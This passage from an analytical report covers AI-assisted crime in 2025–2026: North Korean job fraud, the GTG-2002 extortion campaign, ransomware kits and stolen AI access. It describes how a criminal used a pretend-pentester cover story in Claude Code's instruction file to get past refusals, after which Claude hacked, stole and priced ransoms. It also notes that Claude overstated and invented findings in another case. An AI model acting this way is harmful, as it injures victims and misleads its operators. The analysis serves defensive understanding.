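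North Korean teams have since turned to recruiting people from Iran, Syria, Lebanon and South Africa to sit job interviews using their real faces. A North Korean then takes over the job. The security firm Flare counted at least 14 Iranians recruited since 2024, some of whom were offered $500 a month. At least two of them received a formal offer from a US company.

The new checks seem a likely reason for the change. A stand-in who can turn his head and insult Kim Jong Un on request passes both tests, and at $500 a month he costs little compared with a US programmer's salary. But NBC's account does not prove the link, and 14 people is a small number compared with a workforce of thousands. Other teams have kept using AI. In June 2026, *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Nisos had infiltrated a group that relied on AI in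 interviews.

### Fake employers and the "Contagious Interview" accounts

North Korean hackers also pose as employers. In a campaign that security researchers call Contagious Interview, they offer jobs to software developers and send them coding tests that contain hidden malware.

On 22 October 2024, someone connected to this campaign created four accounts with Anthropic. Automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the user abandoned the other two without entering any prompts. Based only on the campaign's past behaviour, Anthropic thought the hackers might have wanted Claude to improve their malware or write convincing tests and phishing messages.

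The ban kept the hackers off Claude but did not stop the campaign. Anthropic cited outside research that put the number of victims at more than 140 by August 2025. *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia warned about the hackers, whom they called WaterPlum, and said they had infected more than 30,000 devices. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns US IT Workers as North Korean Hackers 'WaterPlum' Use AI* (2026), the hackers had used AI face swaps and sent $10.71 million in cryptocurrency to North Korea. They steal this money directly from jobseekers, so it does not pass through a payroll.

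### The people who host laptops and lend identities

US prosecutors have described in detail the help that the IT workers buy. Christina Chapman, the best-known helper, hosted laptops at her home in Arizona from October 2020 to October 2023. Investigators raided the house in 2023 and found 90 laptops, organised to show which machine was for which worker (Gerut, 2025). She also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme*.

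Court documents quoted in Schneier on Security's *First Sentencing in Scheme to Help North Koreans Infiltrate US Companies* (2025) show that Chapman also put the workers' paychecks through her own financial accounts. The workers used 68 stolen American identities and earned about $17.1 million from 309 US companies and two international ones. The radio station WYSU (2025) reported that they also tried and failed to get jobs at two government agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

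In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. She had pleaded guilty but claimed she had helped the workers unwittingly. The judge also ordered her to give up about $284,000 meant for the North Koreans and to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged them, according to Fortune (2025). Her fees therefore came to about 1 percent of the wages.

The $17.1 million averages about $55,000 for each of the 309 companies. These were six-figure jobs, according to The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm*, so the average is roughly half a year's pay or less, and many of the jobs probably did not last long. Chapman had been hosting laptops for two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the scheme could get people into Fortune 500 companies without a chatbot, as long as someone in the United States would take delivery of the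 laptop.

Later cases involve the same kinds of help.

| Case | Employers affected | Money | What the helpers provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, sentenced July 2025 | 309 US companies and two international ones | $17.1 million in pay | A home for the laptops, and accounts for the wages |
| Nationwide action, June 2025 | More than 100 | At least $3 million in costs to the employers | Homes for the laptops, and shell companies |
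| Five guilty pleas, November 2025 | More than 136 | Over $2.2 million in revenue | Stolen or false identities, and homes for the laptops |
| Indictment, October 2026 (allegations) | About 70 | Over $3 million in revenue | Homes for the laptops, false documents and a shell company |

The money column mixes two kinds of loss. In the June 2025 case, the $3 million covers employers' spending on lawyers, network repairs and other damage, according to Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms*. An employer that discovers a false employee may have to pay these costs on top of the wages it has already lost. In the same action, the FBI seized 29 accounts used for laundering. HR Dive reports that they held only "tens of thousands of dollars", which suggests that most of the wages had already been transferred elsewhere.

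The Justice Department announced that four of the five people who pleaded guilty that November were US nationals and the fifth was a Ukrainian identity broker. They had compromised the identities of at least 18 Americans, according to *North Korea’s high-tech crime ring busted*.

In the latest large case, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges on 13 October 2026 against 14 people, two of whom were under arrest. Prosecutors accuse those two, Michael James Bostelle of Pennsylvania and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo of Texas, of hosting laptops between 2019 and 2026 and helping workers use false documents to get jobs or verify bank accounts. A third American, whom prosecutors have not charged, allegedly ran a shell company that received laptops and laundered the paychecks.

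On the same day, the department announced that agents had raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) presents the raids and the $3 million as one operation. But *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the department did not answer when asked whether the two were connected, so the devices may have served other workers and other employers. An FBI agent in Dallas said that each seized laptop could represent one company that had hired a North Korean.

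Agents found 90 laptops in one raid on Chapman's home, but an average of fewer than five per home in Texas. The FBI says the workers have deliberately moved to more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that losing one does less damage. This requires more people, so they look for Americans under financial stress and pay them for a growing list of services, such as appearing on camera, lending a social media account with years of genuine history, and giving fingerprints or a urine sample when an employer asks for one.

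AI can help find these people, as it did with the recruitment posts OpenAI saw, but it can't replace them. A person still has to receive the laptop at a home address and provide any fingerprints required. The bank account also has to belong to someone who passes, or appears to pass, the bank's identity check.

### Extortion after dismissal

Some false employees turn to extortion once they are discovered and their wages stop. The FBI warned in January 2025 that such workers were holding stolen code and data hostage until the company paid a ransom, according to the security firm Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*.

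Companies give these workers access when they hire them, so the workers do not have to break in, and they may not have to plan the theft either. Most have orders to record their screens so that their supervisors can check their daily work, and the recordings are on a computer abroad by the time the employer notices. The FBI says this practice is why the workers almost always take company data.

To demand a ransom, the worker has to name a sum and persuade a company that knows it has been deceived, neither of which was necessary while the worker was on the payroll. In October 2026 the FBI described threats to leak corporate data unless the company paid a large lump sum, and threats of physical violence to demand payment. Some workers had also hired people in the United States to go to victim companies or the homes of laptop hosts and intimidate them. Greig quotes the FBI as saying that paid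 helpers had made threats in person against companies that removed the workers' accounts.

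## August 2025: data extortion with a coding agent

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal, whom it labels GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to do much of the work of breaking into organisations, then to read the stolen files and work out how much to demand for them. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

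Anthropic calls the method "vibe hacking", a term it credits to security researchers. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and lets an AI model write it. Vibe hacking applies the same approach to break-ins. GTG-2002 threatened to publish the victims' files rather than encrypting them, so the value of each theft depended on what the files contained and who would object to their publication.

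The number of victims and the dates of the operation are unclear. Anthropic's shorter summary says that the criminal "targeted" at least 17 organisations, and neither version says how many lost data or received a ransom demand. The August report places the activity in "just the last month", but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, says the company identified it in June. A trade article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201* dates the theft to July, and Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* says the operation lasted more than three months.

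The timescale matters because speed is a large part of the argument that this case was new. Seventeen organisations in one month is about one every two days, compared with one every five days over three months. One month is the better-supported figure because Anthropic's investigators repeated it in a video interview. A transcript of the interview is in a dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

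### The instruction file and its cover story

Claude Code can read a file of standing instructions, which programmers use to record how they like their work done. GTG-2002 put its preferred methods of attack and a scheme for prioritizing targets in this file. It also included a cover story that the user was testing the security of networks under official support contracts.

Companies hire people to break into their networks and report the weak points, and a tester's requests can look much like a thief's. The investigators said in the interview that the criminal posed as a tester and convinced Claude that the work was authorised. Because the file applied to every interaction, the criminal did not have to repeat the story for each victim.

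Anthropic says the file was only a guide, and that Claude still decided how best to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the demands. According to Alex, one of the investigators, the criminal also told Claude to use whatever it knew and to keep trying until it succeeded.

The file suggests that the criminal already knew how intrusions work, since a complete beginner would have had no preferred methods to write down. Little else is public about this person. Anthropic's published imitation of the file contains an instruction to reply in Russian, but that does not establish the criminal's nationality. Jacob Klein, head of the company's threat-intelligence team, said only that the campaign appeared to come from an individual outside the United States.

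### From a network scan to stolen records

Anthropic divides the operation into five phases. In the first, Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, which let staff connect to an office network remotely, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and type of technology. Alex described the targeting as specific but indiscriminate. The criminal wanted organisations with a certain kind of VPN, for which they might already have a password or be able to guess one, and did not care what the organisations did. That would explain how the same campaign hit both a church and a defence contractor.

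In the second phase, Claude identified the most important servers inside the networks, collected usernames and passwords, and advised on getting wider access during the intrusion. In the third, it wrote and altered malicious software so that security products would be less likely to recognise it, and offered new approaches when the first ones failed. Anthropic does not report how often the new approaches worked.

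The fourth phase was data theft and analysis, and the fifth was extortion. The victims included the defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers. Claude extracted Social Security numbers, bank account details, patient information and defence documents whose export is restricted by US law.

The interview describes the attack on the church in the most detail. After getting in through the VPN, Claude looked for the computers of administrators and finance staff, gathered financial records, and found information about members and donors. Alex said it was as if Claude had been at the keyboard, with the criminal gently nudging it. After finishing with one victim, Claude moved on to the next.

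Alex also thought Claude could find and copy the data before a person had time to review and understand an alert. Large companies have automated defences that might react sooner, but a church probably doesn't.

### Putting a price on the files

Once the data had been stolen, according to Alex, the criminal asked Claude to analyse it and develop an extortion scheme. To find what someone would pay to keep secret, Claude extracted thousands of individual records, including identifiers, addresses, and financial and medical information, and organised them by how they could be used to make money.

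Claude picked out the church's donor records as leverage. The threat would be to reveal who gave money and how much, on the theory that the church would pay to keep its parishioners' donations private.

Klein said Claude then estimated what the stolen data would sell for on the dark web, used that estimate to suggest a ransom, and helped write the note. According to Anthropic's written account, Claude also studied the victim's financial data to decide how much to demand. The investigators' simulated example of such an analysis lists the organisation's budget, cash holdings, investments and endowment. Their simulated ransom note presents the demand as a fraction of what the victim stands to lose if the data is released.

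A thief who can sell the data has little reason to accept less from the victim than a buyer would pay. The victim cannot pay more than it can raise, and has little reason to pay more than a leak would cost it. Anthropic has not published a real calculation, so outsiders cannot tell how Claude used these factors or whether its estimates were accurate.

The estimates of what victims would pay may be unreliable. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, so the hackers had to check its results. They could test a password by trying it, but an extortionist cannot easily tell whether a model has overestimated what a hospital will pay, because the hospital might refuse for many other reasons.

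GTG-2002 did not have to give a specialist a share of the ransom for the estimates, whatever their quality. DragonForce's data-analysis service could cost more than $100,000 on a ransom of $500,000.

Anthropic gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin in its section on the ransom notes, but reports in its key findings that direct demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. The criminal may have made the larger demands outside the notes, or the two passages may be inconsistent. If all 17 organisations received a demand within the range given for the notes, the criminal asked for between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million in total.

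Nobody has reported that any victim paid. Gizmodo calls the scheme the most profitable AI-assisted cybercrime so far and attributes the description to Anthropic, but the same article says it is unclear how much the hacker extorted or how many victims paid. Anthropic's account gives no earnings, so it cannot support a ranking by profit.

### The profit plans

Claude also wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which set out several ways to make money from one victim. The company published a simulated plan with four options.

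| Option | Source of the money | How the plan would get it | Estimate in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extortion | The organisation | Threaten to reveal salaries, sell donor data and report the organisation to regulators | Probability of success |
| Selling the data | Other criminals | Sell donor information, financial documents and contact details | "Guaranteed" revenue |
| Targeting individuals | Major donors | Threaten to disclose their donations | A range for each person and a possible total |
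| A layered approach | All of these | Extort the organisation, approach individuals at the same time and fall back on selling the data | Maximum revenue |

The investigators replaced every figure in this plan with a description in brackets. In its summary, Anthropic says its own team created the example "for research and demonstration purposes". The plan therefore shows the kind of document Claude produced, but its details are weaker evidence than Anthropic's direct statements about the real ones. In those statements, Anthropic mentions extorting organisations, selling data to criminals and extorting individuals. It also refers to strategies with more than one way of getting paid, though only the simulated plan explicitly describes a combined option.

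The options partly undermine each other. An organisation that pays is buying secrecy, and it gets much less secrecy if the criminal is also writing to its donors or has already sold the list. The plan recommends starting with the organisation and turning to the alternatives later, which avoids some of this problem. But the victim has only the criminal's word that the data will not be sold after it pays.

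None of the options involves taking money from the victim's bank account, although other simulated documents refer to banking details and the ability to make wire transfers. The simulated ransom note includes a threat of financial fraud if the victim refuses to pay. Anthropic does not report that GTG-2002 attempted a transfer, sold any data or contacted any individual donor, so the extortion of organisations is the only part of the plans known to have gone ahead.

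### The ransom notes

Claude designed the notes to look alarming, and they appeared when the victims' computers started up. They included exact financial figures, employee counts, and threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay, with penalties that increased in stages. Each victim got a separate email address for replies.

The simulated note, which Anthropic's team wrote after analysing files from the real operation, is addressed to a defence manufacturer. It names the executives and lists stolen data such as contract numbers, employees' tax identification numbers and quality-control records with failure rates. It threatens to send the material to export-control agencies, competitors and newspapers, and warns of cancelled contracts, fines and the closure of the business. It offers sample files to executives who doubt the theft, and promises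 that if they pay, the thief will delete the data and provide a security assessment.

Writing a note like this requires reading the files and understanding the victim's business. Failure rates would interest the manufacturer's customers, while export-controlled documents would interest the government. A person could write an equally specific threat, but would need time to go through hundreds of gigabytes of records from an unfamiliar industry. Using Claude made it practical to do this for each victim.

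Whether it made anyone more likely to pay is unknown. An organisation with two or three days to decide on a six-figure ransom can consult lawyers and the police, and may conclude that paying will not keep the data secret. Detailed figures might frighten its managers, but the managers also need to know exactly what was stolen to warn the people affected, and the figures give them that information.

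Anthropic does not report whether any victims replied to the ransom demands, or who answered them if they did. One of its simulated documents includes negotiation recommendations, with points to raise against a government financial institution, including its large customer base, possible fines, the political consequences and the risk to its operating licence. Constantinescu (2025), in *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign*, writes that the criminal relied on Claude Code even for ransom negotiations, but Anthropic does not describe any exchange between Claude and a victim.

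### The case in seven steps

The table separates what Claude did from what the criminal did and what nobody has reported.

| Step | Who carried it out | What the sources report |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | AI and human | The criminal decided what kind of target to look for; Claude scanned for vulnerable organisations and moved from one victim to the next |
| Gaining access or trust | Mostly AI | Claude carried out much of the intrusion under the criminal's guidance; the origin of any passwords the criminal already had is unreported |
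| Finding what is worth money | AI, at the criminal's request | Claude sorted the records and estimated what they would sell for |
| Setting the demand | AI; human approval unreported | Claude worked out the amounts from the victims' finances; nobody has reported whether the criminal changed them |
| Persuading the victim to pay | AI for the notes; the rest unreported | Claude wrote the threats and deadlines; nobody has reported who answered the victims |
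| Receiving the payment | Unreported | The notes demanded bitcoin; nobody has reported who controlled the wallets or whether any money arrived |
| Making the money usable | Unreported | Nobody has reported how the criminal planned to turn bitcoin into spendable money |

GTG-2002 used AI to judge how much a victim could pay, a use OpenAI had not reported in its 2025 scam cases. Claude also went beyond advising in the second step, running commands on the victims' networks and acting on the results. In the third and fourth steps it worked more like a consultant, providing analysis and recommendations that the criminal could accept or ignore.

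The last two steps would have been difficult to automate with a coding agent alone. To spend the ransom, the criminal would probably have needed a launderer or an exchange willing to open an account. Nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that Claude dealt with either, but the criminal could have arranged this elsewhere without leaving a trace in Anthropic's logs.

### Could one person do the work of a team?

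Anthropic concluded that a single operator could achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team with AI's help. Klein was more careful in an interview with The Verge, quoted in OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. He said a sophisticated individual could now conduct an operation that might otherwise have required a team of such people. He added that in this case Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

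The case supports Klein's first statement, about a skilled criminal getting more done, reasonably well. One person apparently ran intrusions in several industries, had thousands of records sorted and produced a separate demand for each victim. The case is weaker evidence that anyone can now do this. Anthropic wrote that traditional assumptions about the link between an attacker's skill and an attack's complexity no longer hold, but GTG-2002 brought their own methods. The same report describes a ransomware seller who depended on Claude to make the product work, which is better evidence about people with few skills.

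Anthropic also did not say how large a team the campaign would have needed, or how long the criminal spent steering it. For the later espionage campaign, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports Klein's estimate that the work would have taken about ten people. "A team" could mean three people or fifteen without a similar estimate for GTG-2002, or a comparison with what one experienced extortionist could do using ordinary automated tools.

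The "end-to-end" remark is harder to defend, because Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations" in its earlier vibe-hacking findings. It contrasted those findings with the espionage campaign, in which it estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself.

The two statements can both be true if "end-to-end" meant that Claude took part in every stage of the attack, as Klein said in the video interview, and not that it ran the attack alone. Even then, the description covers only the stages up to the ransom note. The November wording was also useful because it made the new case look like a bigger step, just as the August wording had emphasised how far the extortionist had gone. The video describes a person giving Claude a guide, steering it gently and asking for an extortion scheme, which puts Claude's role somewhere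 between the two statements.

In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called the August case scary and a significant improvement over what had been possible even a few years earlier. One of his readers suspected that Anthropic was overselling its agent's part in the crime, because AI companies like to advertise how powerful their products are. heise online's *Threat report* described the disclosure as unflattering to AI and unusually concrete, since it covered real events rather than laboratory tests.

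Anthropic may well have had both motives. A company can benefit from a story about how capable its model is and still be embarrassed that a criminal used it to extort a church. Readers can't infer from either motive how much of the work Claude did.

### The missing technical evidence

Anthropic's August report describes the malware and includes simulated documents, but it does not name any victims or list indicators of compromise. Security researchers usually publish these indicators, such as server addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, with a report on an attack so that other organisations can search their own networks for them.

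The loudest complaints about this came in November, after the report on Chinese espionage. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, said that report contained no indicators and nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products could already detect the techniques. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's "prior" report was odd too and complaining that indicators were missing "again". He did not name the earlier report, but the August one fits his description.

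Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the espionage campaign but wrote that the public could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. The same questions remain unanswered for GTG-2002, the August case.

Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. The August report had also mentioned sharing technical indicators with key partners. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the November attacks and got no answer.

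Sharing indicators privately can protect the organisations that receive them, but a small organisation like the church in this case is unlikely to be among them, and independent researchers still can't check the account. Published indicators could have confirmed that a particular server or program belonged to an attacker, but only the prompts and outputs could show that Claude chose the ransom. Anthropic could have released more of the prompts and outputs with the victims' details removed, but it printed imitations instead.

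Little new information has become public since. The AI Incident Database lists three reports on Anthropic's August cases: the company's own announcement and two trade articles about it. None comes from a victim, the police, or a security firm that examined the damage.

The evidence that a model can do this kind of work is stronger than the evidence about this particular case. CyberScoop reports that earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University built a system that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Anthropic provides better evidence of what Claude did than of how far the attacks succeeded, and its claim about a whole team depends on a comparison it has not published.

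Anthropic later changed its practice to some extent. Its September 2026 report includes a section of indicators for a Russian espionage operation.

### The bans and the new detection

Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, according to its summary. The summary also says that the company had developed a classifier, an automated screening tool, for this type of activity, while the full report says that it had begun developing one. Anthropic also added a second detection method to its normal enforcement and shared indicators with partners and authorities. It did not publish a measure of how well the classifier or the second method works.

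Klein described these tools as parts of a layered defence. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers to catch what the training misses, applies further checks afterwards, and checks new accounts for suspicious signs. The cover story got past the first two layers. Blocking every request about breaking into networks would stop that trick, but would also block legitimate testers and people who ask Claude for help with an infected server.

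If GTG-2002 had kept copies of the stolen data, it could still publish or sell them after the ban, and the deadlines in the ransom notes still applied. Anthropic did not mention warning the victims in its account of its response, whereas in the November case it said it had notified affected organisations where appropriate.

On a forum that reposted Anthropic's summary, one commenter objected to the word "disrupted" for action taken after the crimes. Another replied that the word was accurate because the operation was still going on when Anthropic stopped it. Both have a point, because the ban may have prevented further attacks without helping the first 17 victims.

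A third commenter noticed that using a company's model had exposed the criminal. Others on the forum expected investigators to lose this advantage as freely downloadable models improved. For the time being, criminals also kept using Claude. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one theft of data belonging to about 200 organisations in which AI agents did nearly all of the work.

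## 2025 to 2026: criminal products and stolen AI access

GTG-2002 had to frighten each victim into paying. Criminals who sell ransomware, card numbers or false identities to other criminals leave that work to their customers. They still have to win buyers' trust and collect payment, but the buyers sought out the product and know what it is for. In 2025 Anthropic caught several people using Claude to build such products. By 2026 criminals were also trading access to AI.

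### Ransomware at a fixed price

GTG-5004 is Anthropic's label for a UK-based seller who advertised ransomware on at least three dark-web forums from January 2025. The seller apparently could not write or repair the encryption without Claude. The product improved in stages over the following months as the seller kept directing Claude.

The seller charged $400 for the ransomware alone and $800 for the ransomware with a web console for managing victims and tools for controlling infected machines. The third product, which cost $1,200, was a crypter, which disguises other programs so that antivirus software doesn't recognise them. Anthropic calls all three "ransomware packages", although only the $400 and $800 products on its price list included ransomware. The seller advertised the products to criminals while claiming they were for education and research only.

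Large ransomware groups instead take a share of each ransom, and that share has been shrinking as they compete for affiliates. Flare's *Ransomware-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a group called The Gentlemen was offering affiliates 90 percent. Its administrators would still earn $50,000 from a $500,000 ransom, and GTG-5004 would have to sell 63 of the $800 kits to match that. But a seller with fixed prices gets paid even if the buyer never infects anyone.

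The kit locked files and, according to Anthropic, included a tool for checking payment and restoring the files. The buyer still had to get into a victim's network, decide on a ransom, negotiate it and launder the proceeds.

It is unknown whether anyone did so with this software. Anthropic's summary says that the packages "were sold" to other cybercriminals, but neither the summary nor the full report mentions a buyer, an income or a victim. The same report has slightly better evidence of use for malware from a Russian-speaking developer, who understood Windows well but relied on Claude to write the code. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. People had uploaded them from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that the malware might be in active use.

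Unskilled criminals could get ransomware without Claude. Cyjax's *A Pressing Matter Part I* describes forums where they can buy malware, source code and builders (programs that generate ransomware to order), and also covers free builders. Claude seems to have changed who could supply ransomware. Someone who might otherwise have bought a kit was able to develop one and offer it for sale, though perhaps without making much money.

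### Cards, profiles and identities

The same report's chapter on fraud has four shorter cases. One is a bot that wrote messages for romance scammers. The other three are services that help fraudsters find victims, check stolen goods or pass as someone else.

| Case | What the criminal built with Claude | Evidence of sales or use |
|---|---|---|
| Card shop | Software that checked stolen cards through three outside services and switched between them when one failed | The shop was operating, by invitation only; no figures for cards, customers or income |
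| Victim profiling | A system that sorted stolen browser data and described each victim's habits | The criminal demonstrated it on a forum; no known sale or attack |
| Synthetic-identity service | Unspecified parts of the service | The service had launched; nothing about customers or what they received |

A stolen card loses its value once the bank cancels it, so a shop that can tell which cards still work has a better product. The Spanish-speaking owner of this shop used Claude Code to maintain and improve the service. Anthropic says such work would typically need a team of skilled developers, but doesn't say how much of the shop existed before the owner started using Claude.

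The profiling case started with stealer logs, the files that password-stealing malware collects from an infected computer. These can contain thousands of web addresses, and a criminal who buys a batch has to work out which victims are worth pursuing. The system labelled the sites by type, such as social media or games, and ranked them by how often the victim visited. This helps with two of the money steps, choosing the victim and finding what is worth money. Anthropic concluded that the profiles would allow more sophisticated targeting. That is plausible, but the public evidence is a demonstration to other forum members. It does not show that a profile led to a theft, or that the rankings identified better victims than a simple search for bank names would have.

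The last case, a synthetic identity service, is barely documented. A synthetic identity usually combines real and invented details to make a fictitious person, and criminals can use it to open accounts. In Anthropic's report, the sections on this service's methods, its impact and the person behind it are identical to those for the card shop, including the reference to three card-checking services. The text fits the card shop and was almost certainly pasted under the identity service's heading by mistake.

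The only remaining evidence is one sentence, which says that an actor "successfully launched an operational synthetic identity service" and used Claude for various components. The report's introductory pages mention false identities again but add no facts. Readers can't tell whether the service sold forged documents, personal data or finished accounts, and have no basis for attributing the card shop's technical features to it. In a smaller repetition, a sentence about refining "evasion techniques" appears word for word in both the profiling case and the account of the Russian-speaking malware developer. It makes little sense in the profiling case, which involves a program that sorts browsing histories.

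Anthropic's 2026 report describes another card shop in more detail. Its owner was a French speaker with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. Customers used the shop through the messaging app Telegram, where they could see each cardholder's personal details and a map of victims' addresses. The web address imitated that of the French national police, which Anthropic believes was branding and not an attempt to deceive victims. The owner's platform also made leaked French databases searchable, including one with about 400,000 telecoms records that contained bank account numbers. The owner did some of the development work with an AI access key stolen from another company. The report again gives no sales figures.

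### The trade in stolen API keys

An API key is a secret code that lets software use an AI model, and the provider bills the key's owner for that use. Developers often expose their keys by accident in published code, mobile apps or websites, and thieves constantly search for them. Password-stealing malware also collects API keys and session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website.

According to Anthropic, someone who steals a key to an AI service gains "loot", "compute" and "cover". The thief can resell the key or use it to run their own work at the owner's expense, and an investigator who examines that work will first see the owner's name. Some intruders in 2026 used all three advantages by switching their attacks to a victim's keys as soon as they found them.

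Much of the resale goes through services that Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls transfer stations. They pass a customer's request to an AI company through somebody else's account and return the answer. Many of their adverts are on Chinese-language marketplaces, and many of their customers are ordinary developers who want a discount. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026), who works for the login-security company Okta, found prices 70 to 90 percent below the official ones in some cases.

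The owner of the key pays for these discounts. In cases Unit 42 investigated, thieves connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Kirk also mentions a bill of nearly $1 million, perhaps from the same incident, and a $25,000 bill that a software architect received in April 2026. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of getting the money back.

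The thief does not have to set a ransom or persuade the victim to pay, because the AI company bills the victim automatically. But the thief earns only a fraction of that bill. If a station sells access at 80 percent off, $1 million of use brings in about $200,000, split between whoever stole the key and whoever runs the station.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a supply chain in which one party scanned the internet for poorly protected AI systems, another tested them, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent below the usual price. Pillar Security, which employs Cohen and Fogel, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy systems between December 2025 and January 2026. Not all of these sessions involved the marketplace, because a separate campaign accounted for 60 percent of the traffic by late January.

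Data from infected computers gives some idea of the supply of stolen AI access. Kirk's team examined a collection taken from 5,871 machines in 162 countries and released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens. The tokens were for large technology companies as well as AI services, and some gave access to a general Google or Microsoft account, so they can't all be counted as stolen AI access.

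Some cheap access comes from free credits rather than theft from a customer. A service called Poison Claude collected the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud business gives to new users and used them to sell access to the real Claude. A configuration error revealed that the service had nearly 900 active users.

### GTG-50021 and the false Claude

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model, which Anthropic does not name. The software it gave customers also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

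The fraud works because buyers have trouble checking which model is answering. A customer who becomes suspicious is also badly placed to complain, because they tried to get around the official price. The group could earn twice from one person, first from the subscription and then from the credentials, although Anthropic reports neither the number of customers nor the income. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the group used AI to build any of this, so the promise of AI access may only have been a way to attract victims.

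Others have used the same bait. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which the fake software stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thief each new login, so resetting a stolen password did not help for long. *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, May 2026) describes password-stealing malware that posed as Claude Code and other programming tools across 88 web domains. It does not connect the malware to GTG-50021. Unit 42 warns customers of transfer stations that they may get a worse model than the one advertised and that the operator may search their conversations for sensitive data.

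### What a ban achieves

Closing an account works best against someone who has little invested in it. The North Korean hackers behind Contagious Interview gave up their remaining accounts as soon as Anthropic banned the first two. Anthropic does not report that GTG-5004 returned either. But a developer can only report a return it recognises, and a seller who came back under a new name with a stolen key would be hard to identify.

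Other banned users returned quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI found that a probable Russian influence operation it had already banned was using ChatGPT again, to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers in blocked countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool.

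None of these was a fraud gang, and Alibaba has far more money than a ransomware seller, but criminals can buy access from the same kind of supplier. The studio behind the deceptive dating apps got access to Claude through Chinese resellers and rotated through accounts in much the same way. A reseller spreads the cost of replacing banned accounts over all its customers, so each customer may notice only a short interruption.

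Anthropic now asks some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a blocked country, and bans those who fail. This makes new accounts more expensive to create. It does less to stop the use of stolen keys, because a stolen key belongs to a real customer who would pass the check. Kirk recommends that owners cap the spending on each key and restrict it to known network addresses, which would leave a thief with much less to sell.

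A ban also applies only to one company's models, and OpenAI has noted that criminals may use models from several. They can avoid AI companies entirely by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The clearest example from 2026 is a state surveillance system that a consultant in Mali used Claude to build for monitoring the country's mobile phones. The finished system ran on local models in the client's facilities, and Anthropic acknowledged that its ban had stopped the consultant's development work but not the system. A criminal could likewise write a product with Claude and run it on another model.

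Criminals who lack the hardware to run a model can use other people's. The marketplace that Cohen and Fogel investigated looked for models that organisations were running on their own servers without a password, where no AI company is watching for misuse. Sellers also advertise models with the safeguards removed. CSO Online (2026) reports that the security firm Halcyon counted 1,486 posts about AI tools on criminal forums, markets and Telegram channels in February 2026, compared with 38 in December 2025. The posts are advertisements, and one seller can post many. Several unrelated sellers use the best-known brand, WormGPT, and some take the money and deliver nothing.

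The demand for stolen access to Claude suggests that many buyers still see a difference between it and free models. It is unclear how many of these buyers are criminals, because developers looking for a discount and people in blocked countries use the same resellers. GTG-50021's customers paid for Claude and received another model. The number who noticed could be some evidence of how much the difference matters in practice, but Anthropic does not report it.

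## 2025 to 2026: romance scams in which AI does the talking

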